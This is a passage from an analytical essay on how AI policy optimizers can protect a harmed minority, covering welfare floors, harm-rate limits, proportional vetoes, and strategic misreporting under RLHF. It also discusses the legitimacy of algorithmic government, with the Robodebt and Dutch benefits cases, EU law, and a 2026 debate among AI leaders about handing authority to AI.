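This is reasonable for a system that makes thousands of small decisions, since people can lose on some and gain on others. It is much less reassuring when somebody can lose 50 from one decision. If nobody knows who the ten are, every resident's expected gain under A is 0.49, so a floor on expected welfare does not exclude A.

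A council that wants to protect whoever turns out to lose has to apply the floor to outcomes. But a floor of zero on outcomes would also forbid the seat-belt rule, which leaves 990 residents 0.2 worse off. A floor of −1 seems better, because it allows the seat-belt rule and still forbids A. It would also forbid the oral polio vaccine, however, because a child paralysed by the vaccine might never have caught polio without it. For measures like that, a council would have to choose between a floor on prospects and no floor.

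### What happened to 2,387 annotators

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors on real preferences about a language model's answers. In their main dataset, people in five countries chose between pairs of answers. They kept the 2,387 annotators who had made at least 20 choices, estimated what each valued, and calculated how well each would fare if one model served them all.

Floors were compared with three other methods, and some annotators fell below zero under all three. The first method maximized total welfare. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a language model on people's choices, which pools everyone's answers without recording who gave them. The third answered each question as a randomly selected annotator would.

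Nobody fell below the chosen floor, because the method forbids it. Average welfare dropped further as the floor rose, and a small number of people accounted for most of the drop. If the researchers removed one of these people from the data, everyone else did better.

That could make protection unpopular, since the majority could see who they were losing so much to protect. In the town, the other residents lose 69.3 units for each of the ten who is spared. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe an opposite limit, which caps how far accommodating one person may lower the average welfare of everyone else. The two limits might conflict if a council adopted both.

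### No worse off than what?

For the annotators, zero meant the welfare they would get from a model that chose between each pair of answers at random, not the status quo. No company offers such a model, so an annotator could be above the floor and still be much worse off than with the model they used last year.

Applied to the town, the choice of baseline can change the decision completely. The table assumes that everyone knows who the ten are and that the optimizer may use lotteries:

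| What "zero" means | Minimum for each of the ten | Minimum for everyone else | Best permitted choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | B, with a 0.6% chance of A | 301 |
| A random choice between A, B and doing nothing | −16.57 | 0.43 | B, with a 34% chance of A | 364 |
| A coin toss between A and B | −24.85 | 0.65 | The coin toss itself | 395 |
| Policy A, already in force | −50 | 1 | A | 490 |

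In every row, the council could truthfully announce that no resident would fall below zero. Under the random baselines, it could say this and still have a one-in-three or one-in-two chance of imposing A. When the baseline is a coin toss, the ten are entitled to more than A would give them and everyone else to more than B would, so no policy satisfies everybody and the town has to toss the coin.

Engineers face the same choice. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) is about customers who sell electricity to a crowded grid. The designer picks a fallback and compares only the options that are at least as good as the fallback for everyone. One suggested fallback is that nobody exports any electricity. Compared with that, a household counts as better off even if it may sell only half of what it sold last year.

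A baseline that moves every year can be just as misleading. Suppose each resident may lose up to 1 unit a year, measured from the year before. The same ten people could then lose 50 units each over fifty years without a breach of the floor. The council could prevent this by measuring losses from a fixed date, or by limiting what a person may lose in total.

The most natural baseline for a new policy is usually what would happen if the council did nothing, including any harm. While polio is spreading, for example, some children will become paralysed if none are vaccinated.

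### Limiting how many people may lose

Some researchers limit the number of people harmed instead of the size of the harm. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) caps the "harm rate", the chance that a treatment policy leaves a person worse off than no treatment would. The method deals with outcomes that are either good or bad, such as survival or death.

Policy A has a harm rate of 1%. A 1% limit would allow it even if the ten people it harms lost 500 each, but would forbid the seat-belt rule because 99% of residents would lose 0.2 each. So a harm rate is a sensible measure when all the harms are about equally bad, as with deaths, but not when they range from discomfort to disability.

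### Must everyone gain?

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar et al., 2025) studies a stricter rule called "uplift", which requires every type of person to do better with an AI system than alone. The system draws up a shortlist and the user chooses from it. Suppose Alice picks the best of three driving routes 90% of the time and otherwise mistakes the second best for it. If a map shows her only the best and the worst, she always picks the best.

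A shared shortlist that maximizes total welfare can leave some users worse off than if they had chosen for themselves. For example, if 99% of users want one thing and 1% want the opposite, the list will suit the 99% and may harm the rest. Uplift rules this out, but it may be impossible if users' favourites do not all fit on the list. Even finding out whether it is possible is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case.

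When uplift is possible, it may reduce welfare only slightly. In one set of simulations, the largest drop was from 0.989 to 0.954. Song and colleagues also found that a little randomness can help, because an occasional unusual item is very valuable to the few people who want it, and everyone else can ignore it. Residents cannot ignore a public policy in the same way.

Policy B passes the test because everyone gains 0.3 compared with doing nothing. But the test would also let anyone who gains nothing block a measure that does them no harm. For example, a resident with no teeth could block fluoridation. For public policy, it seems better to require that nobody loses much than that everybody gains.

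### Collective consent

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) starts from people's judgements of what is acceptable. Each voter ranks the options and says which ones they approve. A rule then produces a list of options that have "societal consent", and someone else chooses from the list later. The list can include every option or none. An optimizer could make the choice, with no access to options that voters had ruled out.

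This consent is looser than the consent a patient gives a surgeon, because an option can be on the list even though some people refuse it. Dong and colleagues propose three reasons for leaving an option off: too few people approve it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

An approval threshold meets the support requirement by keeping an option on the list only if at least a given share of voters approve it. In the town, 990 residents would presumably approve A, so it passes any threshold up to 99%.

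To protect minorities, the researchers adapt an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981, the proportional veto: a group with a certain share of the voters can veto the same share of the options. According to *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026), others have applied Moulin's idea to choosing sites for wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel, where a small community may bear most of the burden. In the new version, called the disapproval veto core, a group S out of n voters blocks an option if

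- nobody in S approves it, and
- everybody in S prefers the same set of other options to it, and that set makes up more than 1 − |S|/n of all the options.

The core consists of the options that no group can block. In effect, the voters share a veto budget equally. Removing one of three options takes a third of the budget, and the ten have only 1% of it, so they cannot block any option.

The ten would therefore have to prefer more than 99% of the options to A. With three options, they prefer the other two, or 67%, so they cannot block A. Blocking it would take 334 residents who all disapproved of A and ranked it last. The ten could block A by themselves only if there were at least 101 options and they all ranked A last.

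The disapproval veto core can also keep an option that hardly anyone approves, if the people who reject it do not agree on enough alternatives. Dong and colleagues correct this with the approval-weighted veto core, which compares the size of the objecting group with the number of people who approve the option, instead of with the whole electorate. An option then needs the approval of at least half the voters. If everyone else approves A, blocking it from a list of three now takes 251 objectors instead of 334, but the ten still need a list of 100 options.

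Neither version accounts for how much anyone has at stake. The ten have the same power whether each would lose 2 units under A or die. A group of 334 residents who slightly dislike a measure could block it even if it would save ten lives. A proportional veto helps a large minority that the majority regularly outvotes, but it gives very little protection to a few people with a great deal to lose.

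The length of the list also matters, and the optimizer may write the list. Adding 98 trivial variations on B would let the ten veto A, while adding 98 variations on A instead would let them remove only the worst version of A. A council that uses this rule should therefore control which options count as different.

### When there is a better option

Dong and colleagues' final rule, the disapproval Smith set, can protect the ten without giving them a veto. It compares options in pairs. A voter counts in favour of B over A if they approve B but not A, or if they approve neither and rank B higher. A voter who approves both does not count. The rule keeps an option only if it beats or ties with every other option, either directly or through a chain of such results.

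If all 1,000 residents approve of B and the ten disapprove of A, then B beats A by ten votes to none, because the other 990 find both acceptable. The rule therefore removes A, and would do so even if only one person objected to it. This fits a common view about the town, that it is wrong to impose a terrible loss on a few people when there is an alternative everyone can accept.

However, this protection is fragile because it depends on voters being truthful, as Dong and colleagues assume they are. If 11 of the winners falsely said that B was unacceptable, A would beat B by 11 votes to 10. If most residents also disapproved of doing nothing, A would be the only option left.

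They tested the rules on five datasets: surveys about elections, preferences about who should receive a kidney, dilemmas for self-driving cars, artificial elections, and people's opinions of AI answers to ethical questions. In the last of these, each of 319 cases had four possible answers, which annotators could rank and mark as unacceptable. The table shows how often each rule let through at least one answer that it arguably should have excluded:

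| Rule | Fewer than half approved it (319 cases) | A minority could have blocked it (319 cases) | Someone rejected it although everyone approved another (175 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority approval | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Disapproval veto core | 52 | 0 | 154 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 0 | 0 | 132 |
| Disapproval Smith set | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval-weighted core, then Smith set | 0 | 0 | 0 |

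Most of the zeros follow from the definitions, but the other figures indicate that these failures happen often with real opinions. The disapproval veto core did even worse in the election surveys. It let through a candidate with less than majority approval in all nine cases, and typically only 4% of voters approved of the least popular candidate it kept. Combining the last two rules avoids all three problems but can leave few options. In the kidney cases, it usually cut a list of 100 possible recipients to about one.

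Stronger vetoes can also lower overall welfare, as Kizilkaya and Kempe found in *k-Approval Veto* (2025). They propose a scale in which a number, k, sets how much protection minorities get, from almost none to the full proportional veto. A council could use it to choose a compromise, but even the full proportional veto would not protect a group as small as the ten.

### What if people lie about their losses?

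Floors give people a reason to exaggerate. Under a floor of zero, a resident who dislikes B could claim that B would leave them 1 unit worse off. The optimizer would then have to reject B as well as A, and the town would lose 300 units because of one false claim. If the town used the plain sum, the same claim would lower B's score by only 1.3.

*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) explains why protecting the worst-off person is harder when a system adds random noise to hide individual records. If the result depends only on the worst-off person, changing one record can change the whole result, whereas a sum would barely change. The paper therefore maximizes a sum, but acknowledges that this ignores how evenly welfare is spread.

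Ordinary training methods are also vulnerable to exaggeration. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under RLHF, annotators whose choices are not perfectly consistent can always gain by overstating the strength of their preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues look for training methods that limit this incentive. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, and approximately so if nobody can gain more than some small amount.

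Letting a randomly chosen resident decide is strategyproof, because that person can do no better than name their true favourite. But there is a 99% chance that this resident would pick A. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this method can lose almost all the achievable welfare, and that the worst case occurs when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. The ten are in that position. Among the 2,387 annotators, the loss was 26%.

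A rule that ignores how strongly people feel is hard to manipulate but does not protect the ten. A floor protects them only if the system can find out what they would lose. The best compromise is probably to let anyone claim a serious loss, but check the claim against medical or financial records before it can block a policy.

### What if nobody can measure the harm?

A floor covers only what the system measures. If A caused the ten constant pain but the optimizer recorded only income, all of them might appear to be above the floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues say their own guarantees hold only as far as their estimates capture what people care about. When they estimated the annotators' preferences with a more flexible formula, the new welfare figures correlated at 0.79 with the old ones. That is fairly close, but some people just above the floor on one estimate could be below it on the other.

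Even good measurements of outcomes may not reveal how many people a policy harmed. Suppose a trial finds that 50 in every 1,000 people fall ill without a new additive and 40 in every 1,000 with it. Of every 1,000 people, the additive may have protected ten and harmed nobody, or protected 50 and made 40 others ill. The results fit both possibilities because nobody can observe the same person with and without the additive.

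*Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) deals with this by calculating the lowest and highest harm rates that fit the data. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) likewise treats a limit on harm as something people must decide without knowing the exact harm rate. In the example, the number harmed could be anywhere from zero to 40. A council that may harm no more than ten people could assume the worst and reject an additive that may be harmless, or hope for the best and risk making up to 40 people ill. More detailed data would narrow the range. For instance, if everyone who fell ill with the additive had kidney disease, and hardly anyone with kidney disease had fallen ill without it, the council would have good reason to suspect harm.

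### When no policy meets the floor

Floors work only if at least one option satisfies them all. If doing nothing is an option, floors set at the level of doing nothing can always be met. Floors that promise people a decent standard of living may be impossible to meet. If ten people lose 50 each under A, and every alternative, including doing nothing, makes somebody lose 80, then no option keeps everyone above −20.

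Vetoes can fail in the same way. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example in which one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a. Under a strong version of the veto, each voter can remove their last choice, and together they can remove b because each prefers something else to it, so no option is left. Moulin showed that giving a group more veto power than its share of the voters creates this risk.

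One solution is to lower everyone's floor together until some policy meets it, then choose the policy with the highest total among those that do. This makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. In the example, it selects A, because losing 50 is better than losing 80. But an optimizer should not lower the floor on its own. It should report that no policy meets the floor, so that the council can look for new options or consider compensation.

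### Who sets the numbers?

Every method here depends on a number that cannot be calculated, such as the level of the floor, the baseline, the harm rate or the size of the veto. The reason for having a floor may suggest where to put it. In 1879 the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wanted society to maximize total happiness, still insisted on more than zero happiness for the least favoured class. According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), he feared that a society which pushed these people any lower could not survive politically, and did not think they had a right to the minimum. On that reasoning, a floor protects people who might cause unrest, which ten residents out of 1,000 are unlikely to do. A floor based on what the council could justify to each of the ten would be much higher.

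Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that floors and weights concentrate power in whoever sets them, and they leave open who that should be. They add that developers already make such choices when they decide whose answers to use in training, usually without saying how this affects anyone's welfare. If a floor is written down, the ten can at least see it and argue about it.

It also matters when the floor is set. A council that has seen the scores and wants A can get it by setting the floor at −60. If the council has to publish the floor before the search begins, it cannot choose the number to suit the policy.

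## What makes the decision legitimate when an AI proposes or makes it?

Even if a council publishes its floor in advance, it may have no right to choose for the ten, or to let an AI system choose for them.

That right, or legitimacy, is different from public acceptance. Residents may willingly obey a mayor who stole the election, or ignore a lawful council they dislike. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without engaging with political philosophers' work on it. Those philosophers disagree about what an AI's good record would prove, for example if its policies for the town turned out better than the council's year after year.

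### Should the better decider decide?

On the instrumental view, a procedure is legitimate if it produces good results. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sets out an argument of this kind, which he takes from Estlund:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produced them, and we should judge procedures by whether they reach the better ones.
2. Some people are better than the rest at recognizing these outcomes.
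3. If those people had most of the power, decisions would be more likely to be legitimate.
4. So authority should be concentrated in them.

Estlund rejects this conclusion, which he calls the threat of "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. The argument for it looks stronger if we replace the experts with the town's AI, because anyone can check the AI's record.

An AI that has raised total welfare every year has shown that it can do that, but its record doesn't show that it can judge how much the losses of the people harmed should count. It may be much better than any councillor at predicting how many people a policy will harm, but that does not make it any better at that judgment.

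Even on purely factual questions, good results can be a reason to let everyone vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that the majority of a large group is usually right if each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their mistakes are independent. If 1,001 residents each had a 55% chance of picking the better of two policies, the majority would be right about 99.9% of the time, more often than an AI that was right 95% of the time. Real residents read the same news and talk to each other, so their mistakes are not independent and the true figure would be lower.

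Danaher has a different objection to judging only by results. A court that cared only about accuracy could justify treating witnesses cruelly if cruelty produced better evidence. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, accepts that a good enough end can sometimes justify an objectionable use of power, but only when nobody could achieve something comparable by less objectionable means. The town usually has such means, since the AI can publish its proposals and the council can vote on them. The town then loses the benefit of good proposals that the council rejects or takes too long to adopt. That loss may be large, and in a fast-moving epidemic it could include deaths.

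### Equal say and public reasons

The procedural view judges a decision by how people reached it. Everyone should have an equal say, hear reasons they can understand, and have a chance to object. An AI that ruled alone would treat residents equally but give none of them a say. Danaher prefers to consider both process and results, because even a respectful and inclusive meeting can make a clearly disastrous decision.

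Lazar asks three questions about any power that some people have over others: what it is used for, how it is used, and who holds it. The town's AI could do well on the first two by pursuing good ends, following published rules, treating like cases alike and allowing appeals. Lazar denies that this would give the AI, or the people who run it, the right to govern. He holds that competence alone never gives anyone that right, which has to come from the governed through a democratic process. Such authorization is a little like consent, except that a resident can be on the losing side of the vote.

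Suppose an AI imposes policy B without anyone's authorization. Everyone gains 0.3, so no resident has a complaint about what B does to them. On Lazar's account, the town as a whole can still object, because its members have a collective right to determine who exercises power over them and how.

Lazar also argues that authorization has to be public. In his example, a town decides to appoint 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, a stranger orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. She may be a real constable, but she cannot prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority.

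For the same reason, he thinks, governments must be able to explain the systems they govern with. The explanation has to be good enough for a reasonably competent citizen to tell whether officials are using their power properly. Governments do not have to explain every decision to every person. Explaining the whole system is more urgent when each decision matters little but together they matter a lot. Policy A would call for explaining both the system and the individual decisions, since it affects the whole town and ruins ten people's lives.

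### Setting priorities in health care

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a more practical standard in the 1990s. They were thinking of insurers and health services, which cannot pay for every treatment and have to turn some patients down. Reasonable people disagree about the right principle for doing this, so Daniels and Sabin looked for a process that even those patients could accept as fair. They called it "accountability for reasonableness", and it has four conditions:

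| Condition | What it would mean for policy A |
|---|---|
| Publicity | The council publishes the decision and its reasons, including the expected loss to the ten |
| Relevance | Fair-minded people would agree that the reasons bear on the decision |
| Revision and appeals | Residents can challenge the policy, and the council can change it when new evidence or arguments appear |
| Enforcement | A court or regulator makes sure that the council meets the other three conditions |

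An AI could make some of this easier, for example by publishing every option it considered and who would lose under each. "The model gave A the highest score" would fail the relevance condition, because nobody can assess it as a reason. "A produces 190 more units of welfare than B" would probably pass. The ten could agree that the extra welfare is relevant but deny that it is enough to justify A, so the council could meet all four conditions and still choose it over their objection.

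Appeals are hard to arrange because sending the town's objection back to the optimizer will produce the same answer if the objective hasn't changed. Someone else has to hear the appeal, and that person needs the power to question the objective as well as the calculation.

The conditions also allow unelected decision-makers. This is reasonable for a committee that ranks treatments within a budget that politicians set, and might be for an AI in the same position. It is much less convincing when the decision is whether to impose a heavy loss on people who weren't asking for anything.

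### The threat of algocracy

Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms collect and organize the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part. He does not mean that machines seize power, and officials may still sign every decision.

Danaher is concerned that nobody will understand the reasons for such systems' decisions. This concerns him more than the common worry that they collect people's data secretly. He argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so he sees it as a threat to legitimacy even if the decisions are good.

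Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an example. People used to put books with books and kettles with kettles. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is space, which is more efficient, but workers cannot find anything unless the software directs them. Each step towards this arrangement made sense to the people who took it. Danaher fears that governments will likewise move gradually from systems that are easy to understand to systems that nobody can understand.

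Danaher argues that people who are subject to coercion must be able to examine and criticize the factors a system relies on, though not every technical detail. In his view, knowing what the system is for is not enough, even though most taxpayers could not say exactly how a tax office decides whom to audit. He thinks it will be hard to build systems that people can examine in this way, because companies keep their methods secret, machine-learning systems often cannot explain their outputs, and each new system interacts with many older ones.

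Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, answers that opacity is not objectionable in itself. It undermines a government's legitimacy only when it leads the government to violate the public's rights or its own obligations, and algorithms do not seem to have obligations of the relevant kind. Volkov therefore concludes that standards designed for human rulers apply less forcefully to algorithms. The claim about opacity is persuasive, but the conclusion about algorithms gives a council little help, because the council still has obligations when it installs one. If residents are entitled to know why the town chose A, the council owes them an explanation, which it cannot give if the algorithm is opaque to it.

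Danaher does not want to dismantle these systems, which can find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss. He also discusses Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious biases, but notes that programmers can build the same biases into the software. He considers four ways of keeping people involved, from human review to merging people with machines, and doubts that any would be enough by itself.

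Human review might fail because the reviewers have too little time. If an AI sends a council 50 proposals a week and the councillors meet for five hours, they have six minutes for each. They could read policy A's total in that time, but they would be unlikely to discover the ten unless they appeared on the proposal's first page.

### Who controls the objective?

Kasy wants democratic control of what AI systems maximize for two reasons. First, private companies mainly pursue profit, so appeals to their managers' conscience will achieve little without pressure from workers, journalists, consumers or governments. Second, self-determination is valuable for its own sake, and people who depend on each other can achieve it only by deciding some things together. He argues that they also need control over the data and computing power behind the systems. A town that rents its optimizer from a company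 might write the objective itself but have no way to check what the system does with it.

Giving the most control to the people most affected, as Kasy proposes, would favour the ten, who would easily lose an ordinary vote. Democratic control can give the town the right to choose an objective, but the ten would still need an exemption or a floor.

### The case for delegating

A better argument for delegation is that democracies already do it. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates and let regulators decide which medicines are safe to sell. Some people may lose their jobs when a central bank raises rates to keep prices stable for everyone, and the public doesn't vote on each rise. Most people accept this because parliament chose the bank's aim, can question its governor, and can change the law.

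A council could give an AI power on similar terms. It might let the system adjust traffic lights or clinic appointments for two years, using a published objective and a floor, with an independent body to hear complaints. The AI would then be exercising the council's power, with no right to rule of its own. This seems to satisfy Lazar's demand for authorization, and it doesn't assume that good results confer a right to rule.

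The comparison with a central bank is weaker when the AI's objective is broad. A target like "keep inflation near 2%" rules out most of what a central bank might otherwise do, but almost any policy is compatible with "maximize the town's welfare."

Delegation also has to be reversible. A government can replace a bank governor within weeks, but a town that has dismissed all its planners may have nobody to take over from the AI. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, call this "failure by success". Good early results encourage a government to use more AI and keep fewer experts, until it can no longer do without the system.

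Human officials can also refuse to carry out instructions. *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) argues that disagreement and friction among officials protect people against tyranny, and that the framers of the US Constitution took this resistance for granted. An optimizer that simply carried out its instructions would not resist, though human officials do not always resist either.

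### Robodebt

From 2016, Australia's government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight. The system took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year unless the person supplied better evidence.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000, averaged over 26 fortnights, was A$1,000 a fortnight, so it looked as though she had been earning that much during the months when she reported no income. The government then sent her a bill. To challenge it, she might have to find payslips that were several years old.

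The government claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people this way. It conceded in court in November 2019 that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt, and later agreed to a settlement. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

People could appeal their debts, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard these cases, ruled several times that the debts had no legal basis. The government did not challenge his rulings, though doing so might have led to a public ruling against the whole scheme. It dropped the debts in those cases and kept sending letters to everyone else. Individual appeals therefore did very little to correct a fault that was the same in every debt, which supports Lazar's view that governments owe explanations to the whole community as well as to the person concerned.

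In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made many of them repay years of childcare benefits, sometimes because of a missing signature. A risk-scoring system helped choose whom to check, and it counted not being Dutch as a sign of risk. The officials doing the checks could not see why it had picked a particular family. The country's highest administrative court upheld the harsh repayment rule until 2019, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

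Neither system resembled an AI that outperforms a legislature. Robodebt's central fault was averaging annual income over 26 fortnights, and people wrote the rules that made both schemes so cruel. So the scandals are poor evidence about how good future AI decisions will be, but better evidence about appeals, because in both countries those who had to prove a computer wrong were often poor and had little help.

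### Do people accept decisions by AI?

Wuttke and colleagues tested how 1,198 people in the UK reacted to AI in government. Each person read three descriptions, about tax, welfare and bail. Some described officials doing the work, as they do now. Others described AI taking over routine tasks and bringing benefits such as greater efficiency, and some of these added a paragraph about a risk. After each description, people rated how far they felt that they were losing control over government decisions:

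| Description | Average sense of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI helps, with benefits | about 4.5 |
| AI helps, but its decisions are hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| AI helps, but its workings are hard to understand | 5.43 |
| AI helps, but the government comes to depend on it | 5.43 |

When people read only about the benefits, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, even though they also felt less in control. When they also read about any of the risks, trust fell below its level for human officials. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

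Some of the effect probably comes from the bad news itself. None of the descriptions included a warning that human officials can also be hard to understand or challenge, as the victims of Robodebt discovered. The experiment was also about administering existing rules, not choosing policy.

An older German experiment comes closer to that choice. In 2020 Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people about decisions made by European Union politicians, by AI alone, or by both together. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of such research, reports that participants considered AI less legitimate when it replaced human decision-makers than when it supported them, and consistently saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. Attitudes may have changed since then, because few of the participants had used a capable AI system.

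Acceptance can also change while the decision stays the same. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer asks people about their experience of a policy issue, and a display shows these experiences next to the predicted support for each policy. In a randomized experiment, 181 people all faced decisions that went against their preferences. Those who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate and reported more trust and a better understanding of other people's views.

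This could be good, since a resident who hears why her neighbours want fluoride may reasonably be less resentful of being outvoted. But the same display might make the ten more willing to accept policy A, even though it would not reduce their loss. A council that measured legitimacy by surveys could therefore improve its score without treating anyone better.

### What does the law cover?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when a law authorizes the decision and includes suitable safeguards. Having an official approve the decision may not be enough to avoid the rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders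 rely on it heavily.

The EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. A European Robodebt built with AI would therefore probably be on the list. For most listed uses, the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the system's output seriously affects them.

A setting that applies to everyone can easily fall outside both laws. Suppose policy A is an additive, and an AI chooses a single dose for the whole town. It makes no decision about any particular resident and may not use anyone's personal data, so Article 22 doesn't apply. If the council votes on the dose, the decision isn't solely automated either. The AI Act doesn't list choosing public policy as a high-risk use. It lists safety components in the water supply, but a system that picks a dose to improve people's health may not be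 one, and the right to an explanation excludes that category anyway. Someone refused a housing benefit by an algorithm would therefore have clearer rights under these laws than any of the ten.

Lawyers usually treat a rule for everyone as a political matter, which citizens can contest by voting, and a decision about one person as a matter of due process. This division works badly for people who are always outvoted.

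Other laws still apply. New Zealand's fluoridation case went to the Supreme Court under an ordinary bill of rights. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined official records to look for possible benefit fraud, because the legislation behind it violated the right to private life. The court ruled on the system as a whole and objected in part that nobody outside the government could check how it worked. The ten could try bringing a similar case if they found out that policy A had harmed them.

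Article 22 could apply, however, if the AI used personal records to treat residents differently. For example, a system that chose which patients got a scarce treatment would be making decisions about individuals.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions over to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios report, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic who said that some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems.

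According to Mills, supporters of handing control to AI make the instrumental argument that once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare it to self-driving cars, which they say should largely replace human drivers once statistics show that the cars are safer.

Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

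On the other side, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. In an earlier lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticized what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will come to run companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his claim that people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026) and stressed that the views were his own.

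On the day the Axios report appeared, Amodei wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Amodei said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. Even if a ruler could decide more efficiently, he said, that would not justify giving up self-determination. An Axios spokesperson said Axios stood by its report.

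Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern, which he called "a terrible idea", and letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei had mixed views about the second and thought some uses might have to slow down or stop to give people time to adapt to job losses. Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they build. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans.

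Altman, too, has called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". On November 30, he and OpenAI's Greg Brockman went further, arguing in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on such limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

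In public, both sides reject government by AI, and they differ mainly over how much else to automate and whether their rivals mean what they say. Amodei's distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle how to treat an optimizer. Whoever sets the dose of an additive may be deciding that ten people will lose 50 each, even though setting it looks like a task. It might be better to ask whether a job involves weighing some people's interests against others'. By that test, designing a cancer drug is mostly a task, while deciding which patients get it first is a matter of government.

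OpenAI's proposed limits are meant for systems far more capable than people. They would make no difference to policy A, because a spreadsheet calculation is enough to select it.
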